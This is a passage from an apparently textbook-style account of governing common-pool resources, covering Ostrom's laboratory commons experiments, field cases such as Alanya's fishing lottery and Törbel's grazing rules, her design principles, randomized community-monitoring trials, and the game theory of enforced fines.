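In this game, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a player's best investment depends on what the others invest. If the other seven invest 56 tokens between them, a player's best investment is 8. If they invest only 31.5, it is about 20, so the more the others hold back, the more a player gains by investing more. Ostrom and her colleagues use "defection" for investing more than the group has agreed.

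Each player puts in 8 tokens in equilibrium whether the endowment is 10 or 25, but the temptation to break an agreement is greater with 25. If everyone keeps an agreement to put in 4.5 tokens, each player gains 40.5 cents a round. A player with 10 tokens who cheats by putting in all of them gains about 76 cents in that round. A player with 25 does best by putting in 20, and gains about 102.5 cents. If the game were repeated indefinitely, grim trigger would sustain the agreement only if the discount factor was at least (76.25 − 40.5)/(76.25 − 16) = 0.59 with 10 tokens, and (102.5 − 40.5)/(102.5 − 16) = 0.72 with 25.

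The game could not go on indefinitely, because a session had 20 to 30 rounds and the experimenters told the players that it would last no more than two hours. Backward induction works for a game with a latest possible round just as it does for one with a known last round, so the theory predicts that everyone will put 8 tokens into the shared resource in every round, whatever their endowment and whether or not they can talk.

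### Playing in silence

These are the results that Ostrom reported for the different versions of the game:

| Version | Tokens each | Efficiency | Investments above the agreed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | 10 | 37% | – |
| No talk | 25 | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 10 | close to 100% | 5% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fines, no talk | 25 | 39% before costs | – |
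| One talk, then fines | 25 | 85% before costs, 69% after | not reported |
| Group chose its own fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Group declined to adopt fines | 25 | 56% | 42% |

Without communication, the groups with 10 tokens came close to the 40 per cent predicted at equilibrium. The groups with 25 earned slightly less than they would have by leaving the pool alone. Few individuals in either condition invested 8 tokens. Groups increased their investment until the return collapsed, cut it back, and then increased it again.

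Many players told the experimenters afterwards that they had put more tokens into the pool if it had paid more than 5 cents a token in the last round, and fewer if it had paid less than 5 cents (Ostrom, 2005, *Understanding Institutional Diversity*). This rule of thumb pushes a group past the equilibrium towards 72 tokens, where the pool gives nobody any extra gain, as happens with Gordon's fishing boats.

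The swings themselves reduce earnings. A group that alternates between 44 and 84 tokens invests 64 on average, the same as a group in equilibrium, but its efficiency is only 9 per cent because its losses in the crowded rounds cancel most of its gains in the others. Eight players with 10 tokens each can invest at most 80 in total, which limits the damage, but with 25 tokens each they can invest 200.

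Ostrom wrote that game theory could not explain the swings or the difference in results between the two endowments. Rules of thumb may explain both. In 1997 Peter Deadman programmed artificial players with several rules like those the students had described. The artificial players' investments rose and fell in the same way, and they ended up near the equilibrium with 10 tokens and near zero efficiency with 25.

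### Talking before each round

In the sessions that allowed discussion, the players went through ten rounds in silence and then learned that they could talk before each remaining round. They left their terminals, sat in a circle, and discussed how much everyone should invest. They then went back and chose in private. After each round they saw the total investment, so they knew whether somebody had broken the agreement but not who.

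The players used the discussions to work out which total investment would earn the most, to agree on how much each person would invest, and to deal with cheating. Since they could not identify the cheats, they scolded them in general terms. Ostrom quotes one player's complaint that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". She reports that such complaints were often sufficient to bring people who had broken the agreement back to it.

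Talk probably helped partly because it got the players to do the arithmetic together instead of reacting to the last round's return. But understanding the game doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. A player with 25 tokens who knows the best total, and trusts the other seven to keep to it, earns 62 cents more by putting in 20 tokens than by keeping to the agreement. Players in that position still kept to the agreement seven times in eight.

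Cheating also did more harm with the larger endowment. If one player with 10 tokens invests them all while the other seven invest 4.5 each, the group's efficiency is still 98 per cent. If one player with 25 tokens invests 20, efficiency falls to 81 per cent, and each of the other seven gains 23 cents instead of 40.5. The result was near-perfect with 10 tokens but only 62 per cent with 25 partly because of the greater harm from each act of cheating, and not just because of the number of cheats.

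These averages come from few groups. In the sessions with 10 tokens, Ostrom counts 19 excess investments out of 368 opportunities. With eight people per group, that is 46 rounds of play, so there were no more than about four groups. Results varied considerably among the groups with 25 tokens.

A single conversation seems to work less well than repeated ones. In a version with 25 tokens that EconPort describes, one discussion after the tenth round raised the group's earnings, but the earnings dropped again after a couple of rounds. Groups that could talk repeatedly kept cooperating, with efficiencies between 40 and 80 per cent.

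### Unequal players and people outside the conversation

Players with equal endowments can agree on equal shares. Steven Hackett, Edella Schlager and Walker made agreement harder by giving four players 24 tokens each and the other four only 8. The group then had to decide how much each player should cut back, as well as how much to cut back in total. In one version players received the large endowments at random, and in another they bid for them in an auction.

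Ostrom reports that talk still raised efficiency from about 49 per cent to nearly the level that groups of equal players reached. The groups came near the best total for this game, 56 tokens. When chance had assigned the endowments, 67 per cent of the investments after talk were exactly 8 tokens, all that a small player had and a third of what a large one had. When the players had paid for their endowments, investments were spread between 6 and 10 tokens. Perhaps people who had bought a large endowment felt entitled to use more of it.

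Pamela Schmitt, Kurtis Swope and Walker instead let only six of the eight players talk. In one version, a computer chose the other two players' investments at random, between 4 and 12 tokens. In the other two versions the outsiders were real people, who could invest what they liked in one and had to stay between 4 and 12 tokens in the other. Talking improved efficiency in all three versions, but the six could not tell whether a high total came from the outsiders or from one of their own, and they could always blame the outsiders. They had the most trouble reaching and keeping agreements when the outsiders could invest freely.

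### Fines without talk

In the versions with fines, the experimenters gave everyone 25 tokens, the larger endowment, because cheating had been more common with it. They also showed the players what each person had invested, so that they would know whom to fine. After ten rounds, each player could pay a fee to reduce another's earnings. The fee was between 5 and 20 cents and the fine between 10 and 80 cents, depending on the session.

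A selfish player has little reason to pay to fine a cheat. Suppose seven players keep to 4.5 tokens each and one puts in 20, which costs each of the seven about 17 cents a round. If one of them pays 20 cents for a fine and it makes the cheat stop, he recovers his money within two rounds, but the other six get the same benefit for nothing. Each would therefore rather somebody else paid. In the last round nobody has a selfish reason to pay, so by backward induction the threat of a fine disappears from every earlier round too.

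People still fined each other. They did it more often when the fee was low and when the fine was large relative to the fee, and they mostly fined players who had invested heavily. But some retaliated against low investors, whom they suspected of having fined them, which Ostrom called "blind revenge". Efficiency rose to 39 per cent before subtracting the fees and fines, which cancelled the entire gain.

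Groups that could hold one discussion before the fines began did much better, at 85 per cent before costs and 69 per cent after. Without a discussion, a group has no agreed limit, so a player may not know why he was fined. But 69 per cent is not far above the 62 per cent of groups that talked before every round and could not fine anyone. With so few groups, the comparison hardly shows whether fines added anything to talk, especially as the players who could fine also knew more about one another's investments.

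### Groups that chose their own fines

Ostrom and her colleagues then recalled people who had already played both the silent game and the game with fines. Six groups held what she called a "constitutional convention" to decide whether to have fines, how large to make them and how much everyone should invest. Four groups adopted fines of 10 cents to a dollar. These were the groups that reached 93 per cent, and they seldom had to use the fines, because only 4 per cent of investments broke the agreement. In the two groups without fines, players exceeded the agreed level 42 per cent of the time.

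The self-chosen fines may not explain the difference. The groups decided for themselves whether to adopt fines, and people who can agree on a penalty may already be more willing to cooperate than people who can't. Six groups are also too few to support a firm conclusion. The experiment does show that users can set up such a system without outside help. In theory, all six groups should have failed to do so, because writing rules takes time and benefits everyone, which creates the same free-rider problem as the resource itself.

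In the 1998 draft of her article, Ostrom noted that no one played grim trigger in any of these sessions. People who found that others had broken an agreement were angry, and they paid for more fines than was good for the group. But their punishments were personal and limited, and cooperation often recovered afterward.

### A resource that grows back

The pool in the Indiana game resets every round, however badly the players treated it in the last one. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan, Lee and Ostrom, 2010) instead used a resource that players could exhaust. *The effect of constrained communication and limited information in governing a common resource* (Janssen, Tyson and Lee, 2014) describes such a game. Five people move figures around a grid of 29 by 29 squares and collect tokens worth 2 cents each. The grid starts with 210 tokens. An empty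 square can grow a new token only if a neighbouring square contains one, so nothing grows back once the last token is gone. The chance of growth is 1 per cent every second if all eight neighbours contain tokens, and about 0.4 per cent if three do.

A group collects the most tokens, an estimated 665, by letting them multiply for most of the four minutes and harvesting them near the end. All five players have to hold back for this to work, because any tokens one player leaves can be taken by the others. Five groups that could see the whole grid played the first three periods without communicating. They averaged 271 tokens, and in the first period they emptied the grid within 150 seconds. They could then chat by computer for four minutes before each of the last three periods, in which they averaged 480 tokens and reached 520 in the sixth.

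In *Science paper*, a post on his website, Janssen wrote that costly sanctions, in this case fines, had no positive effect in the 2010 experiments, while talk had a strong and lasting one. He added that he was not sure why. Groups that had built up cooperation by talking usually kept cooperating after the experimenters stopped the talk, whereas the effect of the single conversation in the Indiana game soon faded. In the chat records, Janssen found no kind of message that went with better results, although groups did better when their members took a more equal part in the conversation.

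### When talking has a price

Talk was free in most of these experiments, but in the field somebody has to call the meeting and travel to it. Ostrom and Walker (1989), in *Communication in a Commons*, ran three sessions in which the players first had to pay for the chance to talk. This recreates the free-rider problem before any discussion starts, since everyone benefits from a meeting whoever pays for it. The problem made it harder for all three groups to agree on a strategy or deal with cheats. Even so, every group held some discussions and used the resource more efficiently as a result.

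In Janssen and Lee's study with Madeline Tyson, 220 students played in 44 groups. Some groups could chat only during the four minutes of harvesting, so typing a message meant collecting fewer tokens. Talking still improved the harvest, but significantly less than when groups had separate time for it. In half of the groups, players could see only the part of the grid within six squares of them, which made no significant difference to the benefit of talking.

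The two studies suggest that the perfect or near-perfect results of the Indiana groups are an upper limit. Real users have to spend time and effort on talking, and a few may keep fishing while the others meet.

### When punishment pays

Experiments on fines have given contradictory results for 25 years. Many found that people cooperate more when they can punish one another, but some also found that the punishment cost more than the extra cooperation was worth. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, suspected that the answer depends on design details that differed between experiments. They therefore varied 14 of them at once, including group size, the number of rounds, the price of punishment and whether players could chat.

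The researchers used a public goods game, in which players contribute to a fund that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. They recruited 7,100 people online to play under 360 sets of conditions, arranged in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish each other. They built a statistical model from the first 160 pairs, then tested it on 20 new ones.

On average, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had, but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everybody contributes everything. In the 20 new pairs the loss was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and might have been due to chance. The effect varied widely between settings. In one of the new settings, punishment cut efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it raised efficiency from 0.63 to 0.81.

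Whether the players could talk predicted the outcome better than any other detail. The researchers measured this by scrambling one detail at a time in the new data and checking how much the model's prediction error grew. Scrambling the information about chat increased the error by 60 per cent. The next most important detail was whether players' money started in their own accounts or in the common fund, and scrambling it increased the error by 18 per cent. The ratio between the cost of a punishment and the damage it did, which many earlier experimenters had studied, made almost no difference.

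This agrees with the Indiana results, in which fines brought little benefit until a group had talked. The model also controlled for how well each group did without punishment, so chat improved the results of punishment beyond what one would expect from groups that cooperated better anyway. Players may have used chat to settle what deserved punishment and who would carry it out, though the experiment was not designed to show this. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could talk, presumably because a group that has agreed on a standard soon has little need to enforce it.

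The model explained about half of the variation among the new settings. The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the same results. Neither group did noticeably better than guessing the average every time, and none of the 553 people beat the model. People who had studied these games professionally did no better than those who had not, so confident claims that fines do or do not work deserve some suspicion when they rest on one or two experiments.

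The study by Alsobay and colleagues also has limits. Its players were strangers typing to each other online, and it used a public goods game, which has no shared resource that can collapse from overuse. The effects of punishment vary between societies, and the players came from only two online platforms.

### A rule from outside

In all the experiments so far, the players themselves decided whom to fine. An authority could impose a rule instead, as Hardin wanted, but a weak rule may be worse than none. Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach found evidence for this in a two-person game that Ostrom describes. An investor could send money to a trustee, and the experimenter tripled it. The investor also stated how much he wanted back. In one version, he could threaten the trustee with a fixed fine for returning less. Only 42 per cent of trustees returned something in that version, compared with 79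 per cent when the investor had no such option. Trustees returned the most when the investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to. Fehr and Rockenbach suggest that people saw the threat as hostile when it was used to enforce an unfair division, and saw restraint as a sign of good will.

In experiments published in 2000, Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis studied people who depend on a real commons. Inhabitants of three rural villages in Colombia played a game in which they decided how much time to spend gathering firewood in a forest, and too much cutting caused erosion and spoiled the local water. Some groups could talk between rounds. Others could not, but had to observe a quota set from outside, with a small chance that an inspector would check and fine anyone who had exceeded it.

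If the villagers had been purely selfish, the quota should have helped a little, since even a small risk of a fine makes cutting less attractive. It did help at first, but the villagers under the quota then increasingly did what paid each of them best, and they ended up doing worse than the groups that could only talk. Cardenas and his colleagues concluded that the regulation had crowded out people's concern for the group. Before the quota, many villagers had cut less than was in their own interest. Afterwards they seem to have weighed the gain from cutting more against the small risk of being fined. Because the inspections were deliberately weak, the experiment does not show how well a strictly enforced quota would have worked.

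## Fisheries, meadows and canals: Ostrom's field evidence

People who share a fishing ground, a pasture or a canal have no experimenter to announce the total taken after each round, so they have to find out for themselves who is taking too much and then do something about it. Ostrom reported that many field studies had found local users doing this, with rules they had made themselves, where central authorities had not stopped them. Elsewhere, the overuse continued. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared successes with failures, relying largely on other scholars' fieldwork.

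### Alanya: lots for fishing spots

About 100 fishers worked from small boats in Alanya, a town on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, when Fikret Berkes studied them. In the early 1970s they were fighting over the best fishing spots, sometimes violently, and the competition had raised their costs. Members of the local cooperative began experimenting with ways to share the spots, and after more than ten years they had a system that worked.

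Each September the fishers in Alanya list every licensed fisher, whether or not he belongs to the cooperative. They also list the usable spots by name, spaced so that one net does not block the fish from the next, and then draw lots for them. From September to January every boat moves one spot east each day, and from January to May one spot west, because the fish migrate along the coast and later return. In 1983, 37 boats shared 34 spots, according to *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (2025), a case file from Arizona State University's SES Library. The crews that drew no spot rested, mended their nets or fished with lines until their turn came. A boat that went out every day would have had each spot about three times by January.

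A small example shows what the lottery achieves. Suppose two boats can choose between a good spot, where the day's catch is worth 10, and a poor one, where it is worth 4. If both choose the same spot, they split the catch, and each loses another 0.5 through tangled nets and quarrels. One boat's payoffs are:

| | Rival at the good spot | Rival at the poor spot |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the good spot | 4.5 | 10 |
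| Go to the poor spot | 4 | 1.5 |

A boat catches more at the good spot whichever spot the other chooses, so both go there and get 4.5 each. With one boat at each spot, they would catch 14 between them. If both avoided the good spot, they would get only 1.5 each. They therefore need to take turns there, which gives each an average of 7 a day, and the lottery determines whose turn it is.

A boat with the poor spot is still tempted to intrude, since it gets 4 by staying there and 4.5 by crowding into the good one. But the crew whose turn it is will be at the good spot early and would lose 5.5 to an intruder, so it has reason to drive him away if the trouble of doing so is worth less than that. The other fishers back the crew up because they want their own turns to be safe. If an intruder earns nothing on a day when he is driven off, he does better to keep to his own spot whenever the chance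 of being driven off is more than one in nine.

In the Indiana experiments, a player who paid to fine a cheat shared the benefit with six others who had paid nothing. In Alanya, the person who loses most from the cheating is already at the fishing spot with a boat, so monitoring takes the fishers little extra effort. They had few infractions and settled them at the coffeehouse. They deposit the list of spots with the mayor and the gendarmes each year, but the agreement is not legally binding. It is *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party finds it worthwhile to keep the agreement without outside enforcement.

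Ostrom nevertheless rated the arrangement as fragile, because it did not limit the number of boats. The main practical barrier to newcomers was having to learn the names and positions of the spots by working with local fishers. If 80 boats had turned up for the 34 spots, each would have had no spot on more than half of its days. Alanya's lottery did not limit the catch either, so it shared out the fish without protecting the stock. FAO's *Strict access rules but no conservation* points out that sharing out a scarce resource requires access rules, and that preserving it also requires conservation.

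### Törbel: no more cows than you can feed in winter

Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais, has limited the use of its common land for more than five centuries. The anthropologist Robert Netting traced its rules through documents that go back to 1224. In 1483 the residents formed an association to regulate the forests, the waste land and the alp, the high pasture where cattle spend the summer. Outsiders who bought land in the village gained no right to use them. A rule of 1517, which Netting found still in force, forbade any citizen to send more cows to the alp than he could feed during the winter.

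That limit ties a farmer's use of the free summer grass to the winter hay he cuts on private land, because each extra cow he sends to the alp needs a winter's fodder. He cannot buy cattle in spring, fatten them on the village's grass and sell them in autumn. The total number of cows can grow no faster than the valley's hay supply.

The village also made cheating hard to hide. In the meadow with ten herders, a herder gained 1.5 a season by putting out an extra animal. A fine deters him if its size, multiplied by the chance of paying it, is more than 1.5. If he expects to pay one time in ten, the fine must exceed 15, which is twice what he earns in a season when everyone holds back. If he is almost certain to pay, a fine of 2 is enough. In Törbel the families send their cows up to the herdsmen, and somebody counts them at once, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how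 many it sent. A farmer with an extra cow would have to either declare it and reveal his cheating or lose its cheese.

A local official collected the fines and kept half of them, which gave him a reason to look for offenders. The association also required members to weed and manure the pasture and repair the paths, usually in proportion to the cattle they sent. Cooperation therefore meant contributing work as well as limiting their use of the pasture.

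The closed membership mattered as much as the limit on cows. Because of it, villagers in Törbel who limited their grazing kept the gains, as did their children, whereas in Gordon's fishery new boats arrive until nobody makes a profit. The villagers also kept the population down by marrying late, spacing births widely and emigrating, so not all of the success was due to the grazing rules.

The villagers used private and common property side by side, which does not fit Hardin's choice between private enterprise and socialism. They owned most of the gardens, grainfields and vineyards individually, so they knew how to divide land and chose not to divide the alp. Netting argued that common ownership suits land that has a low or unreliable yield, is hard to improve and is useful only in large tracts.

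### Bodrum, Izmir and Mawelle

Bodrum, about 400 kilometres west of Alanya, had a successful inshore fishery until the 1970s. The Turkish government then encouraged some local fishers to build larger trawlers, and rarely enforced the rule that trawlers stay three miles from shore. The trawlers made good money at first and others followed, until the fleet's revenue no longer covered its costs. The yearly catch stayed about the same, but the catch for a given amount of fishing fell sharply. A cooperative tried to mediate but had disappeared by 1983. By then six groups were competing for the fish, among them small-boat owners, trawler crews, spear-fishers and charter captains who fished to feed their passengers.

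About 1,800 fishers worked in the Bay of Izmir, close to a city of more than a million people who wanted fresh fish. The coast guard patrolled the bay, and trawlers were not the problem there. The fishers had several cooperatives, but each represented only some of them and was in conflict with at least one other group. They had no rules for sharing the fish or limiting the crowding.

Ostrom blamed several things. Both groups of fishers were large, and their equipment varied so much that any limit would have favoured some over others. A lottery for spots, for example, would be of little use to a trawler, which drags its net across many of them. The fishers also had no easy way to reach an agreement and enforce it. Turkish law required a licence but did not limit the number issued, and the ministry responsible for the fishing rules employed nobody to enforce them.

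Mawelle, a village on the south coast of Sri Lanka, is more instructive because its fishers did have good rules. They fished from the beach with nets half a mile long, and the beach had room for only two nets at a time. They launched the nets in a fixed order that gave each one a turn at dawn, when catches were usually biggest. The anthropologist Paul Alexander spent two years there around 1971 and never saw a dispute about the order, although three men were murdered in other quarrels during his stay.

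The fishers could not limit the number of nets. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets, a man with one share received 1/160 of the village's catch. If his two sons inherited the share jointly, each would get 1/320. If one son inherited it and the other helped to make a new net, each would get 1/168. The new net caught no extra fish, so the family's gain came from the other shareholders, who each lost about 5 per cent of their catch.

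A 1933 law was meant to freeze the number of nets at 32, but officials did not enforce it. A new road and a nearby ice factory then raised demand for fresh fish, and prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941. The village had 71 nets by 1945. A government agent agreed to a limit of 77 in 1946, which slowed growth until two local faction leaders got politicians to approve more. When the other fishers tried to keep 24 new nets out of the rotation in 1966, a brawl broke out at sea, and armed police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. In 1971 about a hundred nets shared a beach where twenty or thirty would have been enough, and each went out seven times that year on average.

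The fishers understood what was happening, and many tried to stop it. But they had lost the right to change their own rules, and anyone who disliked those rules could appeal to a politician.

### The design principles

Ostrom first hoped to find specific rules that successful systems shared. Her team recorded 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may take from it, but different rules worked in different places. In 1988, as she described in her Nobel lecture, she gave up this search and looked for more general features that the lasting systems shared and the failed ones lacked. She called these features *design principles*, although the users had not consciously followed them when designing their systems.

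Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed later work on the eight principles and split three of them into two parts each, a change Ostrom adopted. The last column of this table gives a reason each principle might affect what users do.

| Principle | What it requires | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. User boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource | Newcomers cannot take what the users save |
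| 1B. Resource boundaries | Clear limits separate the resource from its surroundings | Users know what they are protecting and which uses count |
| 2A. Fit with local conditions | The rules suit the place and its people | Keeping the rules costs less |
| 2B. Costs in line with benefits | Those who take more contribute more | Each user gets a return on his own work |
| 3. Collective choice | Most of those affected can help to change the rules | Users can mend a rule before it pays to break it |
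| 4A. Monitoring of users | Users, or people who answer to them, watch what others take | Cheats expect discovery, and honest users know that others comply |
| 4B. Monitoring of the resource | The same people check its condition | Users can see whether restraint is working |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start low and rise with repeated offences | Persistent cheating stops paying, and a single lapse does not create an enemy |
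| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply nearby | A misunderstanding does not lead to retaliation |
| 7. Recognition of rights | The government accepts the users' right to make rules | A cheat cannot escape by appealing to an official |
| 8. Nested enterprises | Groups within a larger system organise at several levels | Each group has to reckon with its neighbours |

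Ostrom's account of why such rules last begins with a conditional promise. Each user agrees to follow the rules, except in emergencies, as long as most of the others do. Monitoring the others benefits the group, but it also tells the user whether his own restraint is still worthwhile. Ostrom argued that this private benefit gives users a reason to monitor, whereas theorists had assumed that everyone would leave the job to somebody else.

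Good rules also make monitoring easy. In the irrigated districts of Murcia and Orihuela in Spain, each farmer may keep his gate open for a limited time. The farmer whose turn is ending would like a little longer, and the next would like to start early, so each waits by the canal and watches the other. Farmers around Valencia can take disputes to a water court that has met outside the cathedral on Thursday mornings for centuries. It decides at once, without lawyers.

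Easy monitoring is not enough if users think the work is unfairly divided. In the Philippines, nine irrigation associations known as *zanjeras* maintain a shared dam, which is damaged by floods every year. In 1980 their members owed an average of 39 days of unpaid and sometimes dangerous work, and turned up for about 94 per cent of it. The three associations that supplied 48 per cent of the labour and materials got 55 per cent of the water, and the three that supplied 22 per cent got 20 per cent. An engineer could have raised the harvest by sending more water downstream, but the members did not complain about the way they shared it.

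Penalties were surprisingly low. Some Japanese mountain villages opened their common land only at fixed times and sent "detectives" on horseback to patrol it. The detectives could demand cash and sake from intruders and keep both, but penalties for persistent or serious offenders rose as far as banishment. In the village of Hirano, a detective once found thirty intruders, including heads of leading households, who had entered early because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late for their vegetables. They were fined a donation to the school.

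During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in another of these villages stole wood from the commons at night. Inspectors who saw the thefts said nothing, because they knew the thieves were desperate and believed the trouble would pass. The villagers still limited their thefts out of regard for the commons, and it survived. Such leniency is incompatible with grim trigger, and Ostrom and her colleagues did not find any group using that strategy in the cases they analysed.

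### Comparisons across many cases

The book covers few cases, so Ostrom's colleagues looked for patterns in a larger number. They screened more than 500 published case studies for those that described the users, the rules and the state of the resource in enough detail. Edella Schlager analysed 44 groups of inshore fishers, of which 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and 11 had no organisation. Groups that had their own harvesting rules and fuller rights over their fishing grounds typically got better results.

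Schlager and Ostrom distinguished the right to sell a resource from the rights to enter it, harvest it, manage it and exclude others from it. People who could not sell a resource could therefore still have property rights in it, although economists had often assumed otherwise. The distinction helps explain the village cases. Törbel's farmers could keep outsiders off the alp, while the fishers of Alanya and Mawelle managed their fishing grounds but could not exclude outsiders.

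Shui Yan Tang compared 47 irrigation systems. Farmers managed 25 of them, and 18 of those (72 per cent) performed well. The lecture says 40 per cent of government-run systems performed well, but it gives the count as 7 out of 12, which is 58 per cent. The two groups also add up to 37 systems, not 47. If 7 out of 12 is right, the gap between the groups is small enough to be due to chance. Tang also found that farmers were more likely to have enough water where they followed the rules.

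Wai Fung Lam's study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal is stronger evidence. Farmers governed some of the systems and the national government governed others. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) reports that the farmers' systems did significantly better on physical condition, water delivery and crop production after Lam adjusted for differences in their surroundings. Who governed a system explained more of the variation than its size, the terrain or the number of farmers did. The farmers often built their dams from mud, trees and stones, while many government systems used modern engineering paid for by foreign aid.

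Lam's statistics can adjust only for differences he measured, and some communities may organise their own canals because their members already trust one another.

### Whether the principles cause the success

Ostrom called her principles speculative. They summarise what her long-lasting cases have in common, and she had chosen those cases because they had lasted, the youngest for more than a hundred years. Finding the principles there therefore does not show that they work. Suppose nine in ten villages that ever shared a meadow had closed it to outsiders. About nine in ten of the surviving commons would then be closed, even if closing a meadow made no difference. To find out whether closing helps, we also need to know how many closed meadows failed.

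None of the failed cases in the book met more than three of the eight original principles, and the fragile cases, such as Alanya, fell between the failures and the successes. But the comparison covers only about twenty places, and Ostrom judged the principles and the outcomes from the same case studies. A researcher who already knows that a commons has survived may find it easier to see clear boundaries and fair rules there. Cox and his colleagues covered more than 100 studies in the 2009 version of their review, and two-thirds of them supported the principles. Many of the studies they reviewed have the same weakness as Ostrom's comparison.

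Communities may also have differed before they adopted any rules. In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom described how users decide whether to organise. Each user weighs the gain from new rules against the costs of agreeing on them, changing his habits and monitoring the rules afterwards. Suppose that each of the ten herders gains 7.5 a season from restraint, that monitoring costs him 2 a season, and that reaching the agreement costs him 20 at the start. He recovers the initial cost in the fourth season, so a herder who expects to leave after three seasons loses by joining.

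People who expect to stay are therefore more likely to write rules, and in a repeated game they are also more likely to cooperate without them. Ostrom's other conditions for self-organisation included trust, experience of running local groups and a resource small enough to know well. These would help a community look after a commons whatever rules it wrote, so comparing organised and unorganised communities probably exaggerates the effect of the rules. Small fines may even work because most people already comply, which would make them as much a sign of cooperation as a cause of it. The same doubt applies to the Indiana groups that chose their own fines.

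Changes within a single place are more convincing because much about the community stays the same. Mawelle's fishers did well with about 20 nets and badly with 100 under the same rotation, although the village's population and the price of fish had also changed. In Nepal, a law that nationalised private forests also disrupted villages' control of their local forests. Villagers who had looked after these forests began to overuse them systematically, apparently because they felt they had lost control. The government started handing forests back in 1978, with encouraging results.

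Experimenters can avoid the problem by assigning rules at random. *Learning from regulatory failure* (2024) describes a laboratory game in which groups of university students harvested a simulated resource, some with guidance based on Ostrom's principles for dealing with offenders. According to the article's subtitle, this guidance helped inexperienced groups create wiser enforcement systems. It is still unclear whether outsiders can give a real village rules that work.

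### Monitoring by lottery in six countries

Slough, Rubenson and colleagues reported a much larger test in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (2021). They randomly assigned one principle, community monitoring, to 400 of 747 communities, so the two groups should on average have been equally trusting, stable and well led.

| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
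|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by residents and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

The programmes trained local people as monitors and paid them a modest sum to report every month or quarter on the state of the water or forest. The community then received their findings on fliers or at meetings. The programmes ran for 12 to 15 months. The researchers measured the resources directly, for instance by forest loss, water pollutants or the electricity used by wells, and surveyed residents at the end.

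Most communities took up the practice. In a policy brief on the trials with the same title, Purohit reports that in five of the countries at least 80 per cent of the communities monitored in every quarter. Fewer did so in Brazil, where the partner organisations had less local presence and some of the measuring equipment proved unusable. When take-up is low, the comparison between the two groups understates what monitoring does for the communities that carry it out.

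Across the six countries, communities with monitoring used less of the resource, knew more about it and were more satisfied with it. The effects were modest, and largest where overuse had been most serious. UMBC, a university in Maryland, also describes small effects in one of the water trials, with less pumping and better water after a year.

Monitoring had no consistent effect on *stewardship*, which covers people's disapproval of harmful use and their willingness to help protect the resource. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, and the researchers attribute the difference to each country's existing institutions. In Peru the main threat came from outsiders, and a report on what they have taken does not give a village the power to keep them out. People in the trials may therefore have used less of the resource because they expected their neighbours to notice, rather than because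 they had come to care more about it.

These results support a causal role for monitoring, but they provide little evidence about Ostrom's other principles or about whether monitoring will last without outside trainers and payments. The trials did not test whether monitoring works better when communities also write their own rules and impose their own penalties.

*Cooperation of the commons* (2021), a randomised evaluation in Namibia, tested the effects of giving communities four years of support in jointly managing their shared grazing land and their cattle. The programme led to large and lasting improvements in eight of thirteen indices of social and behavioural outcomes. But its effects on the condition of the land, cattle productivity and household finances were nil or negative, possibly because the communities could not control grazing.

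Whether they can protect it often depends on people outside the village. Recent research does not always consider these outsiders. *Determinants of Community Participation in Collective Management of Natural Resources*, a systematic review published in 2026, examined what leads people in sub-Saharan Africa to join in managing shared resources. It concentrated on local conditions because these influence users most directly and users can often change them. Such a review would cover Mawelle's rotation and inherited shares, but not the politicians and police who decided how many nets the beach would have.

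## Binding promises: fines, side payments and a court-enforced groundwater agreement

Mawelle's fishers knew that their beach had too many nets, but officials did not enforce the limit and politicians approved exceptions. A *binding agreement* is one that an outside party enforces, so that anyone who breaks it ends up worse off than if they had kept it. Enforcement replaces the prisoner's dilemma with a different game, and whether that game is better depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of having to pay it.

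### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a court fines every defection in the running matrix. Defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so any fine f above 2, such as 3, makes cooperating the dominant action. Both players then cooperate and nobody pays the fine. If f is below 1, both still defect, and the fine only makes them poorer.

A fine between 1 and 2 produces a game of another kind. With f at 1.5, the payoffs are:

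| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 3.5 |
| Row defects | 3.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Each player now wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The game has two lopsided equilibria, in which one player cooperates and gets 0 while the other defects and gets 3.5 after paying the fine. If the players cannot tell who is to take which role, they may play a third equilibrium, in which each cooperates at random with probability f − 1 and expects 3(f − 1). That is 1.5 when the fine is 1.5, but only 0.6 when it is 1.2, which is less than the 1 each would get without a fine.

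These figures assume that the court catches every defector. If it catches only one in sixteen, the fine has to exceed 32 to make cooperation dominant. That is more than six times the largest payoff in the matrix, and a player may be unable to pay it. If the court also fines one innocent player in a hundred, the fine has to exceed 38, and someone who always cooperates loses an average of about 0.4 a game in wrongful fines.

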